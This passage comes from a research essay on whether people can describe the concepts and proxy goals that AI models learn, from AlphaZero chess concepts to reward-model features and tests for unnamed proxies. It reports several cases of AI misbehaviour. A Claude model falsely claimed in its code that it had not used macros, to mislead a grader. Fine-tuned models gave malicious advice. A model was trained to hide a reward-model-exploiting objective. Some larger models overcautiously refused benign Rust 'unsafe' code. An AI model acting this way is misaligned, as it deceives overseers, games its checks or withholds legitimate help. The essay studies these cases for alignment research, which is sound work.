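The search produced many candidate concepts, including some that were already known and some that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another network could learn each one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. In the cases they show, students improved much more when trained on the concept's positions than on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

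A second filter tested novelty. The researchers gave the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. In one late layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human ones. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in each set. They kept it only if AlphaZero's directions gave the closer match however many they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so out of every 10,000 at the start, about 175 would have survived:

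10,000 × 0.024 × 0.729 ≈ 175

The novelty filter only indirectly tests what people know. Grandmasters may understand an idea that seldom comes up in their games. The network also represents human games with its own concepts, so a human game can activate a concept that neither player had.

The first filter leaves a larger gap in the evidence, because the researchers never showed people the candidates it discarded. Many of them were probably noise. But the filter would also have removed any real concept too complicated for a network to learn from a modest set of examples, and people might find such concepts especially hard. The study therefore cannot show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. It also covered only concepts that correspond to a single direction, and the researchers accept that others may exist.

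### What four grandmasters learned

The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers gave the grandmasters no names or descriptions for the concepts.

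| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If eight scores rose, two fell and the changes added up to 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, so it is probably real but less certain than the reported standard error implies.

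A more serious weakness is the lack of a human comparison group. The researchers compared their student networks with others trained on random positions, but no grandmasters studied random AlphaZero puzzles, so the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that players who routinely search for unobvious ideas are less prone to it.

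In a puzzle that illustrates one such concept, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that, in one continuation, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

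Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces for a long-term advantage, but AlphaZero combined these ideas in a less familiar way. Schut and colleagues suspect that the program differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. If so, some apparently alien concepts may be unusual combinations of ordinary ones.

Even so, the researchers struggled to say what united the puzzles for a given concept. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify. So people may be able to learn these concepts without a good description of them, which would limit the concepts' use in testing. A grandmaster might learn to recognize such a concept but be unable to give other testers a rule for building positions with and without it.

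### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had years to learn from machines. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) uses a superhuman program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved significantly after AlphaGo's victory, and an increase in novel moves may explain part of the improvement.

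Memorizing a program's most common sequences would also raise the players' scores, so their better moves do not prove that they learned new concepts. But the result fits Olah's expectation that people could learn a Go program's abstractions with enough effort. It also suggests that experts can benefit from a machine's play without researchers first extracting the machine's concepts.

### New words for machine concepts

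Schut and colleagues used chess puzzles, so they did not have to put the concepts into words. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people will generally need new words to discuss what machines have learned. They accept that it may be possible to describe any concept at length in existing words, but argue that people cannot easily refer to a concept without a short name, or combine it with others as English combines "house" with other words in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Using a new word also helps people remember that a machine's concept may differ from the familiar one it resembles. For example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether text was positive or negative and called it a sentiment neuron. That name could suggest a closer match to the human idea of sentiment than they had shown.

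A tester can often use a long description instead of a new word, so this argument is mainly about how convenient it is to describe a proxy. Hewitt and colleagues also recognize that naming a concept does not make it understandable. They think a new word is useful only if the concept is close enough to what people already know for them to learn it.

One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In one experiment, the word stood for a good answer as rated by Google's Gemma model itself. Gemma's answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 on its own ratings when it was asked for extremely "good" answers in this sense, and 3.2 when it was asked for extremely "not good" ones. The difference was modest, but the word had captured part of what Gemma rates highly.

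Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained seven new words for a small Gemma model, each for a simple trait such as brevity or flattery, and asked the model what the words meant (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, 2025). To check the model's answers, they replaced the new word in the prompt with a description or synonym based on those answers. In the table, 0% means the model's usual behaviour, and 100% means as much of the trait as in the training examples.

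| Trait | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The descriptions usually worked well, but some of the synonyms would have misled a person. In an early trial, the model offered "lack" as a synonym for the word trained to produce single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median response of a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. Both models come from Google and may have learned from similar data, so it is unclear whether "lack" would work on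 other models.

People can easily describe all seven traits, so only the model's labels for them are unfamiliar. If a model described one of its aims as "lack", a tester might look for the wrong proxy. A model can also describe a simple trait badly, as it did with frequent use of "like", so a poor description is weak evidence of an alien concept.

Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for a small model to stand for answers that a stronger Gemini model would find more probable. People would struggle to recognize this property by reading the answers. The small model produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with only a few examples. This shows that a word can convey the property to a model, but not that a person could learn it.

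Later work has mostly used learned words to control models. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) is one example. Another is *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, in which Africa and Holmes (2026) trained models to associate harmful behaviour with a new word, then removed the word so that users could not type it.

### Restating machine-made mathematics

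In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, which gave mathematicians many machine-made ideas to restate. For example, an Anthropic model found a faster method for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three numbers from a list add up to zero. Earlier methods took time that grew roughly with the square of the list's length, and the new method's time grows more slowly. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents essentially the same algorithm in a different way.

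Their explanation of its main step took about 18 pages. Two other researchers used teams of AI agents to reduce it to seven. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) then gave a different method for whole numbers that took about five pages in all. The method adapted a technique that other researchers had published in 2010, and it also worked for the version of the problem with any larger odd number of terms, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open. This is good evidence that people understood the machine's idea, because they could simplify the solution and go beyond it.

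Experts also worked through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof used hidden connections between existing concepts and introduced no new ones, although mathematicians had long expected a proof to require them. The proof was one of hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) describes most of the 722 preprints as unreadable, but the quasi-Riemann proof shows that a hard-to-read release can contain ideas that experts already know.

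People have made less progress in restating the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no paper explaining it. Two organizations that support Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof the next day. People therefore know exactly what Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved, but could not yet explain it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

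*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes the first attempts to change this. The proof soon began to get shorter, and a 265-page guide appeared, though it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that required a new type of mathematics. Zador is not a mathematician, and it is too early to be confident. But if this is right, the proof is difficult because it is long and broad. Wentworth similarly expects some machine concepts to be too large for a human mind rather than too strange.

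These cases are encouraging, but mathematics is unusually well suited to description. Every step of a Lean proof follows from definitions that people can inspect. A complete description therefore exists, even if nobody can absorb it, whereas a feature inside a neural network comes with none.

### The cost of teaching

Teaching also takes a lot of time. Four of the world's best players studied 13 chess concepts, and each player looked at 36 to 48 puzzles. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues built for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features. If 1% of them needed teaching and each took an hour to learn, one person would need 340,000 hours, or about 170 years of full-time work. Testers would therefore have to choose which concepts to learn, preferably those most likely to become goals.

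Someone has to suspect that a concept exists before anyone can teach it. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) describes how an AI system that interprets what people want may explain a person's behaviour with concepts it already has and fail to notice that it needs a new one. The paper suggests that the system should always remain somewhat uncertain about its explanation. Testers who interpret a model could make the same mistake. "Go right" explained the CoinRun agents' behaviour well, and the researchers discovered the role of the wall only by investigating further.

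Schut and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem, because it starts from a program's choices instead of a list of known concepts. But it can only separate concepts that favour different choices, so it could not separate the coin from the end wall in the original CoinRun levels.

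## Are trained goals built from features people can describe?

AlphaZero's goal of winning at chess is easy to state, even though its concepts can be hard to put into words. Other models could likewise have goals that people can describe, even if many of their features are indescribable. Whether people can describe a model's proxy goals depends on the features that training builds into its aims and preferences.

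### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a small set of examples) to answer programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the examples contained secure code or presented the insecure code as educational. The model had apparently learned something about the intent behind the code.

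Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They also saw the effect when they trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. They suspect that this training drew on something the model already represented, because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example.

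Researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to study how fine-tuning had changed GPT-4o. They picked the 1,000 features that had become most active after fine-tuning, then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether the model misbehaved. The ten features with the strongest effect all have short labels, which the researchers wrote with help from a language model. The strongest, "toxic persona", responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Six others relate to sarcasm, and the remaining three to fiction or storytelling. Weakening these features made the fine-tuned models behave better.

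These personas work much like proxy goals. A sarcastic or villainous character would give bad advice about cars, so a model that adopts the character does well when trained to give such advice, but the character also does many other things. People recognize such characters immediately, although few would have guessed that training on insecure code would produce one.

The labels are less precise than they look. One of the ten, "misc. fiction/narration", is too broad to describe much, and the words that activate a feature often have no obvious connection with its label. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model. People may therefore find it easier to name the individual features that make up a model's character than to describe their combined effect.

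Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The models probably learned the features from human writing, which helps explain why people can describe them. These findings are weaker evidence about goals that a model might learn from rewards on tasks that few people write about.

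### Surprising behaviour in Anthropic's models

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn a model's activations into short English texts. In one conversation, the texts suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, long before it wrote any Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the prompt's mention of vodka to champagne.

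Researchers found faulty training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. The model had apparently learned to guess a user's native language from slight cues and answer in it. This rule is easy to describe, but nobody had thought to look for it.

In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a programming task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code saying that it had not. The NLA texts described this line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model never mentioned a grader in its answer. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a security incident seemed to be trying mainly to learn how they would be scored.

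There is some reason to expect trained models to adopt the goal of pleasing the grader. A proxy that earns reward on many different tasks has to depend on something the tasks share, and one thing they share is that a grader scores them. This goal is easy to describe, although what pleases a particular grader may not be.

### Readable features in preference data

Developers often train language models using a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. If a few features that people can describe explained most of those choices, testers would have a useful list of proxies to look for.

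In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied seven widely used collections of such choices. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and code. For each collection, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the embeddings of the two answers, which are lists of numbers that represent the texts. Each autoencoder had only 32 features, about four of which were active for a given pair. A language model described each feature from five pairs, and another model checked the description on up to 300 new pairs.

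The features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model and 0.5 for guessing. Movva and colleagues report that the features achieved, on average, 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They also achieved 84% of the improvement that was possible with the full embeddings. The full embeddings must therefore have achieved about

0.67/0.84 ≈ 0.80

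of the reward model's improvement. So of the 33 percentage points that the readable features missed, about 20 were already missing from the embeddings. Only about 13 disappeared when the autoencoder reduced the embeddings to 32 features. Neither loss shows that the missing information is hard to describe, because it could consist of many minor preferences that are each easy to name.

But the 67% may also overstate how much people can describe, because the predictions used each feature's exact strength instead of its description. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) tested the descriptions on a larger collection. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, descriptions from Movva and colleagues' method scored 0.21. Descriptions from the paper's own method, which divides a reward model into 20 parts that specialize in different kinds of conversation, scored 0.38. So even features that people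 find readable can depend on much that their descriptions leave out.

People seem to recognize the features as reasons for their choices. In one collection, some participants explained why they preferred an answer. At least one active feature matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

Some of the features are likely sources of proxy goals. In the same collection, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Most participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so they probably did not object to the subject. Movva and colleagues think it was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could still learn to penalize the subject even in answers where it is relevant. In another collection, people disliked answers that expressed uncertainty, so a model could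 learn to sound sure of everything.

Once researchers can name such a feature, they can correct for it in the training data. Users of the website LMArena tended to prefer unsafe answers to refusals. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of the choices that showed this preference most strongly, then trained a reward model on the corrected data. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

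*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) starts instead from reasons in plain language. A language model suggested why someone might choose each of two options, and the researchers condensed these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. The dimensions covered only 14–17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, and 6% for answers from language models. Yet in experiments on dilemmas and films, each with about 450 people, guiding a preference model towards the named dimensions improved its predictions of new choices. Most differences between two options evidently have little to do with why people choose one.

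A model trained on people's choices does not automatically pick out the differences that matter. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student chose Brown for its small classes, not because it comes first in the alphabet. A standard preference model has no such assumption built in. If it learned the alphabetical rule, it would have a proxy that anyone could describe but few would think to test.

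Researchers have also looked for readable features inside reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) used GPT-4o to label the features because there were too many to read by hand. Its examples include one feature for ethical considerations and another for structured, analytical writing. These examples were selected, so they do not show what share of a reward model's features people could describe.

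### Gibberish that scores well

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that leading reward models can score gibberish above good answers. The same models give random text low scores, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the high scores for gibberish. The models must be responding to something more specific in it, for which people have no obvious name.

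Gibberish could score highly with a reward model because it contains a pattern that also helps predict which ordinary answers people prefer, like the features people cannot see that help image classifiers recognize real photographs. The high scores could also come from interference between ordinary features. One test would be to train a new reward model on high-scoring gibberish and see whether it learned anything about ordinary answers.

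A flaw in a reward model becomes part of another model's goal only if training leads that model to exploit it. Developers usually penalize a model for writing too differently from how it originally did, which makes high-scoring gibberish unlikely, and people would notice gibberish anyway. Fluent text that exploited the same hidden flaw would be harder to notice. The reward model flaws that researchers have found using fluent text are mostly easy to describe, such as giving higher scores to long or flattering answers.

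In another test of extreme scores, Christian and colleagues (2025) looked for the words that reward models score highest as answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Movva and colleagues doubt that such results tell researchers much about realistic prompts, and the same doubt applies to results involving gibberish.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait, such as a preference for cats, from lists of numbers generated by another model. Researchers discard any reply containing more than three-digit numbers and the marks between them, so the trait must pass through the numbers themselves.

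However, the signal may be a side effect of how models store information, rather than a hidden concept of cats or another regularity in the world that people have missed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* discusses two earlier findings about how the trait passes through the numbers, and both point to this explanation. One group suggested that making a model more likely to produce one token can unavoidably make it more likely to produce unrelated ones. Another found that the effect depends on the places where the two models would choose different numbers, and disappears if training skips those places.

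The paper also shows that a test can miss a describable trait if the model's instructions differ from those used in training. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves. Throughout training, the Qwen model's standing instructions told it that it was ChatGPT. When the researchers later asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the same instructions, but in only 0.9% with instructions telling it that it was Qwen.

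Subliminal learning may matter little for how developers train their leading models. The effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted all of a model's weights instead of adding a small set of new ones, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1.

### An audit for a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective so that auditors could try to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with newer tools on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. This model was first trained on invented documents describing a fictional University of Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 biases. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes and avoided advising people to see a doctor. *Diff Mining* (2026) mentions another of the 52, a supposed dislike of a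 feature of the programming language Kotlin.

A single objective, doing whatever reward models favour, explains all 47 habits. It also gives us reason to think the model might act on the other five biases, which a list of the 47 habits would not. Knowing the objective is therefore more useful for predicting the model's behaviour than knowing any one habit.

The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and had different tools in different runs. To succeed, it had to show that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

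With an NLA, the agent could succeed even without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found NLA texts that described this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

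Searching the training data also worked well when the agent had only the early data, which contained the invented documents. The agent often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. It did worse with all the training data because it expected the cause to lie in later training and mostly searched there. An NLA improved its chances then, but NLAs did not significantly increase the number of separate habits it found.

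*Diff Mining* reports another language-based method, which looks for tokens that fine-tuning has made a model more likely to produce. For a model with the same 52 biases, the top tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI", the last of which reflects the biases' shared theme.

These audits cannot show whether training tends to produce describable goals, because people wrote this objective in words. The model learned it from English documents that named its central idea, so a tool that produces English had a good chance of finding it. A goal built on a feature without a name would be a much harder test, because some tools, such as the method in *Diff Mining*, can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary.

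Even this favourable case depended on knowing which layer to examine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier researchers had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLA explanations for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who examined only the later layer could have missed the objective, even though it can be stated in one sentence.

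### The selection effect

Nearly all the proxy goals that researchers have documented are ones that people can describe. This is partly because researchers usually find proxies by testing their own guesses. As an invented example, suppose training produces 100 proxies, of which people could describe 60. Suppose also that researchers have a 30% chance of finding each describable proxy and a 1% chance of finding each of the other 40. They would find about 18 describable proxies. The chance that they would find none of the others is

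0.99^40 ≈ 0.67

A list of known proxies would then contain only describable ones two times in three, even though people could not describe 40% of all proxies.

The studies themselves involve similar selection. Wang and colleagues chose features that caused behaviour a grader judged to be misaligned, based on a written definition. They acknowledge that they already knew about the misbehaviour and could detect it easily. Movva and colleagues dropped features whose descriptions failed a statistical test, and Wojtowicz and colleagues started from reasons written by a language model.

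Wang and colleagues also tried a search that did not require knowing the misbehaviour, looking only at which features became more active on the fine-tuning examples. The toxic persona and three sarcastic personas were still among the top 100. This is encouraging, but somebody would still have to read all 100 and decide which ones looked dangerous, and that person is more likely to worry about a feature labelled "toxic persona" than about one with no clear label.

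The selection is not complete, because people may still notice behaviour caused by a proxy they cannot describe. Similarly, researchers could measure an ability in the X-ray networks that they could not explain. A fairer test would therefore start with surprising behaviour and measure how often people later found a plain explanation for it. On this test, emergent misalignment and Claude's answers in Russian count in favour of describable goals, while high-scoring gibberish is so far a counterexample. But the test would miss a proxy that has matched the intended goal in every situation so far, because it would not have caused any surprising behaviour.

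Changes in a feature can sometimes reveal misalignment before behaviour does. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though their main test still found no misalignment. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but showed 0% misalignment on that test. However, they had already identified the feature, so they knew what to watch.

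### Comparing goals across model sizes

No published study seems to have tested whether people find the goals of larger models harder to describe. The closest is probably Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*. They trained language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language, then tried to work out the reward by fitting a scoring rule that ranked the trained models' non-toxic outputs above toxic outputs from the original models. The rule classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one.

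This result concerns how well researchers can recover a reward, not how well they can describe it. The researchers chose toxicity in advance, so both models had a reward that people could easily name. Joselowitz and colleagues also stress that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so a rule that accurately predicts a model's behaviour may not be the one the model follows. In the same way, "go right" and "get the coin" both explained the CoinRun agent's behaviour in training. *IR³* (2026) also searches a recovered reward for features that exploit flaws in the intended one. If people then tried to describe those features in models of several sizes, the results would bear directly on the question.

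Movva and colleagues' study offers a small hint about the effect of model size. Its reward models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters predicted people's choices about equally well, so the larger one had not learned much extra information that the readable features could miss. But both models are small by current standards, and people's choices are inconsistent enough to limit how well any model can predict them.

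Emergent misalignment would be convenient to compare across models, because researchers can produce it with a few thousand examples and already have a method for finding the features that control it. They could fine-tune models of several sizes on the same bad advice, then measure how well people's descriptions of those features predict when the features are active.

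## Can tests catch a proxy that nobody has named?

Testers usually pick a proxy they can describe and build a test around it, but some methods need no description. The simplest is to put a model in many unfamiliar situations and watch for bad behaviour. This can catch an unnamed proxy as long as somebody notices what it makes the model do.

The weakness of this method is that a proxy may affect behaviour only rarely. If it does so in a share p of unfamiliar situations, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

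(1 − p)^n

If a proxy shows up in 1% of situations, there is about a 5% chance that 300 tests will all miss it (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). For a proxy that shows up in 0.01%, that chance rises to about 97% (0.9999^300 ≈ 0.97), and testers would need about 30,000 tests to bring it down to 5%. A system that handled a million situations a day would still act on the rarer proxy about 100 times daily.

A description of a proxy lets testers directly check the rare cases where pursuing it differs from pursuing the intended goal. For example, someone who suspects that an agent follows the end wall instead of the coin needs only a few levels with the coin away from that wall. Without a description, testers need another way to find such cases. Researchers have looked for inputs on which equally good predictors disagree, and for environments in which an agent does much worse than it could.

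### Training predictors to disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could sort them by animal or by background, and nothing in the training pictures favours either. The paper's method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Every head has to label the training pictures correctly, but training also pushes the heads to give different answers on unlabelled pictures from a wider collection. One head may then rely on the animal and another on the background.

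Simply rewarding opposite answers would not work, because a head that always reversed another's answer would rely on the same feature. DivDis instead makes the heads' answers as independent as possible by minimizing their mutual information:

I = sum over all pairs of answers (a, b) of P(a, b) × log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

This is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's.

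DivDis then finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels a few of them. A picture of a cow in the desert would rank near the top. The person labels it "cow", and DivDis keeps the head that predicted the same label. The person doesn't need to know what feature the other head used, or have a word for it.

In one test, the training pictures showed every waterbird in front of water and every landbird in front of land. The score was accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4% with two heads, compared with 34.8% for two models trained in the ordinary way. Using labels to choose between the two ordinary models raised their score only to 36.0%, probably because both had learned to rely on the background.

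In *CoinRun*, researchers used a related method called ACE on the agent that runs past the coin. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. ACE compared these levels with the training levels and produced two guesses about what the reward had been for. A person could then look at one high-scoring image for each guess and pick the right guess. After further training on the chosen guess, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two guesses, without a person choosing between them, got it in 65.4%.

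The person supplied only one bit of information, but the method also depended on the 50 levels. If the coin had stayed at the end wall in those levels, they would not have shown any difference between the two guesses.

Competing concepts also have to disagree fairly often for these methods to work well. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, found that DivDis does best when the concepts disagree on half of the unlabelled inputs. ACE works at lower rates because it pushes the heads apart only on the inputs where they already disagree most. But the lowest rate in the paper's comparison was 10%. A proxy that shows up in 0.01% of situations would probably not appear at all in 1,000 unlabelled inputs.

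ACE may also be worse at finding alien concepts than familiar ones. It tends to draw a concept's boundary where there are few inputs, such as in the gap between two clusters. Daniels and colleagues justify this by assuming that human concepts have their boundaries there too, citing the natural abstraction hypothesis. Their comparison used pairs of clear human concepts, so it doesn't show whether ACE could find a proxy whose boundary doesn't fall in such a gap. They also warn that heads can learn to disagree about features unrelated to the task.

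### Disagreement in language models

Researchers have tried disagreement methods on language models, but seldom to look for hidden proxies. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on two small language models, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. The task was to detect measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes the measurements of a bad outcome look good. About 10% of the unlabelled examples were cases of tampering. A method designed for this task did best on both datasets. ACE came within one percentage point of it on one dataset and clearly beat the simple baselines on the other.

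Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, put 100 heads on a reward model with 2 billion parameters, which made it only 0.03% larger. They wanted to adapt the model to individual users. After seeing a few of a user's choices, the method weights each head by the number it got wrong:

weight ∝ e^(−errors)

A head with no errors would get about 20 times the weight of a head with three, since e³ ≈ 20. The method improved accuracy by 20% across 32 personalization tasks, but it cannot recover a preference that no combination of heads represents. If all 100 heads had learned the same proxy, reweighting them would not reveal it.

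This could easily happen, because the heads share most of one network. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that reward models with the same pretraining tend to overrate the same answers, even after separate fine-tuning. Models with different pretraining disagreed more. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) describes a way to get varied predictors from one finished model with less compute. The method randomly changes one layer and adjusts the next so that the results still match on familiar data. The copies can disagree on unfamiliar data, but they may share the original model's proxy because they all come from it.

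Asking one model the same question many times is not enough either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on programming tasks with missing details. On one benchmark, the ten programs a model wrote for a task all did the same thing in between 50.3% and 73.0% of these tasks. In those cases, the model had settled on one reading of the task, so comparing its answers gave no sign that another was possible.

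Comparing separately developed models has worked on a larger scale. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, 2025) gave twelve leading models of the time requests that forced a choice between two values, such as following instructions and serving a business's interests. They scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value, and found more than 70,000 requests where the scores differed strongly between models. All five OpenAI models broke or arguably broke the company's published rules on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least.

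One of these disagreements seems to come from a proxy. A user asked for code with "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the programming language Rust. Smaller models helped, but some larger ones refused, perhaps because the word "unsafe" is usually associated with danger. That proxy is easy to describe, but few testers would have thought to check for it.

The researchers still started with human words, generating the requests from a list of 3,307 named values. Their search also relied on the models making different mistakes. All of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this refusal a violation of the rules, but a tester who looked only at disagreements would have missed it.

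### Searching for environments with high regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use a search that needs only one agent. In their main example, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a good proxy for "go to the cheese". The search looks for mazes where the mouse has high regret, which is the gap between the best possible result and its own:

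regret = best possible expected reward − expected reward achieved

Searching for low reward alone would find mazes where the cheese is unreachable. Regret is zero in those mazes and high in any maze where the mouse could have reached the cheese but went to the corner instead.

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, and a mouse that always goes to the corner scores 0 in those and 1 in the rest. Its average is 0.99, so ordinary training, which aims for a high average, can gain only 0.01 by changing its behaviour. But an adversary that picks mazes to maximize regret will choose only from the 1%, where the mouse's regret is 1. Training against this adversary is called minimax regret, because it minimizes the maximum regret. Without assuming that anyone knows the proxy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if training comes within ε of the lowest possible maximum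 regret, the agent's expected reward will be within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels.

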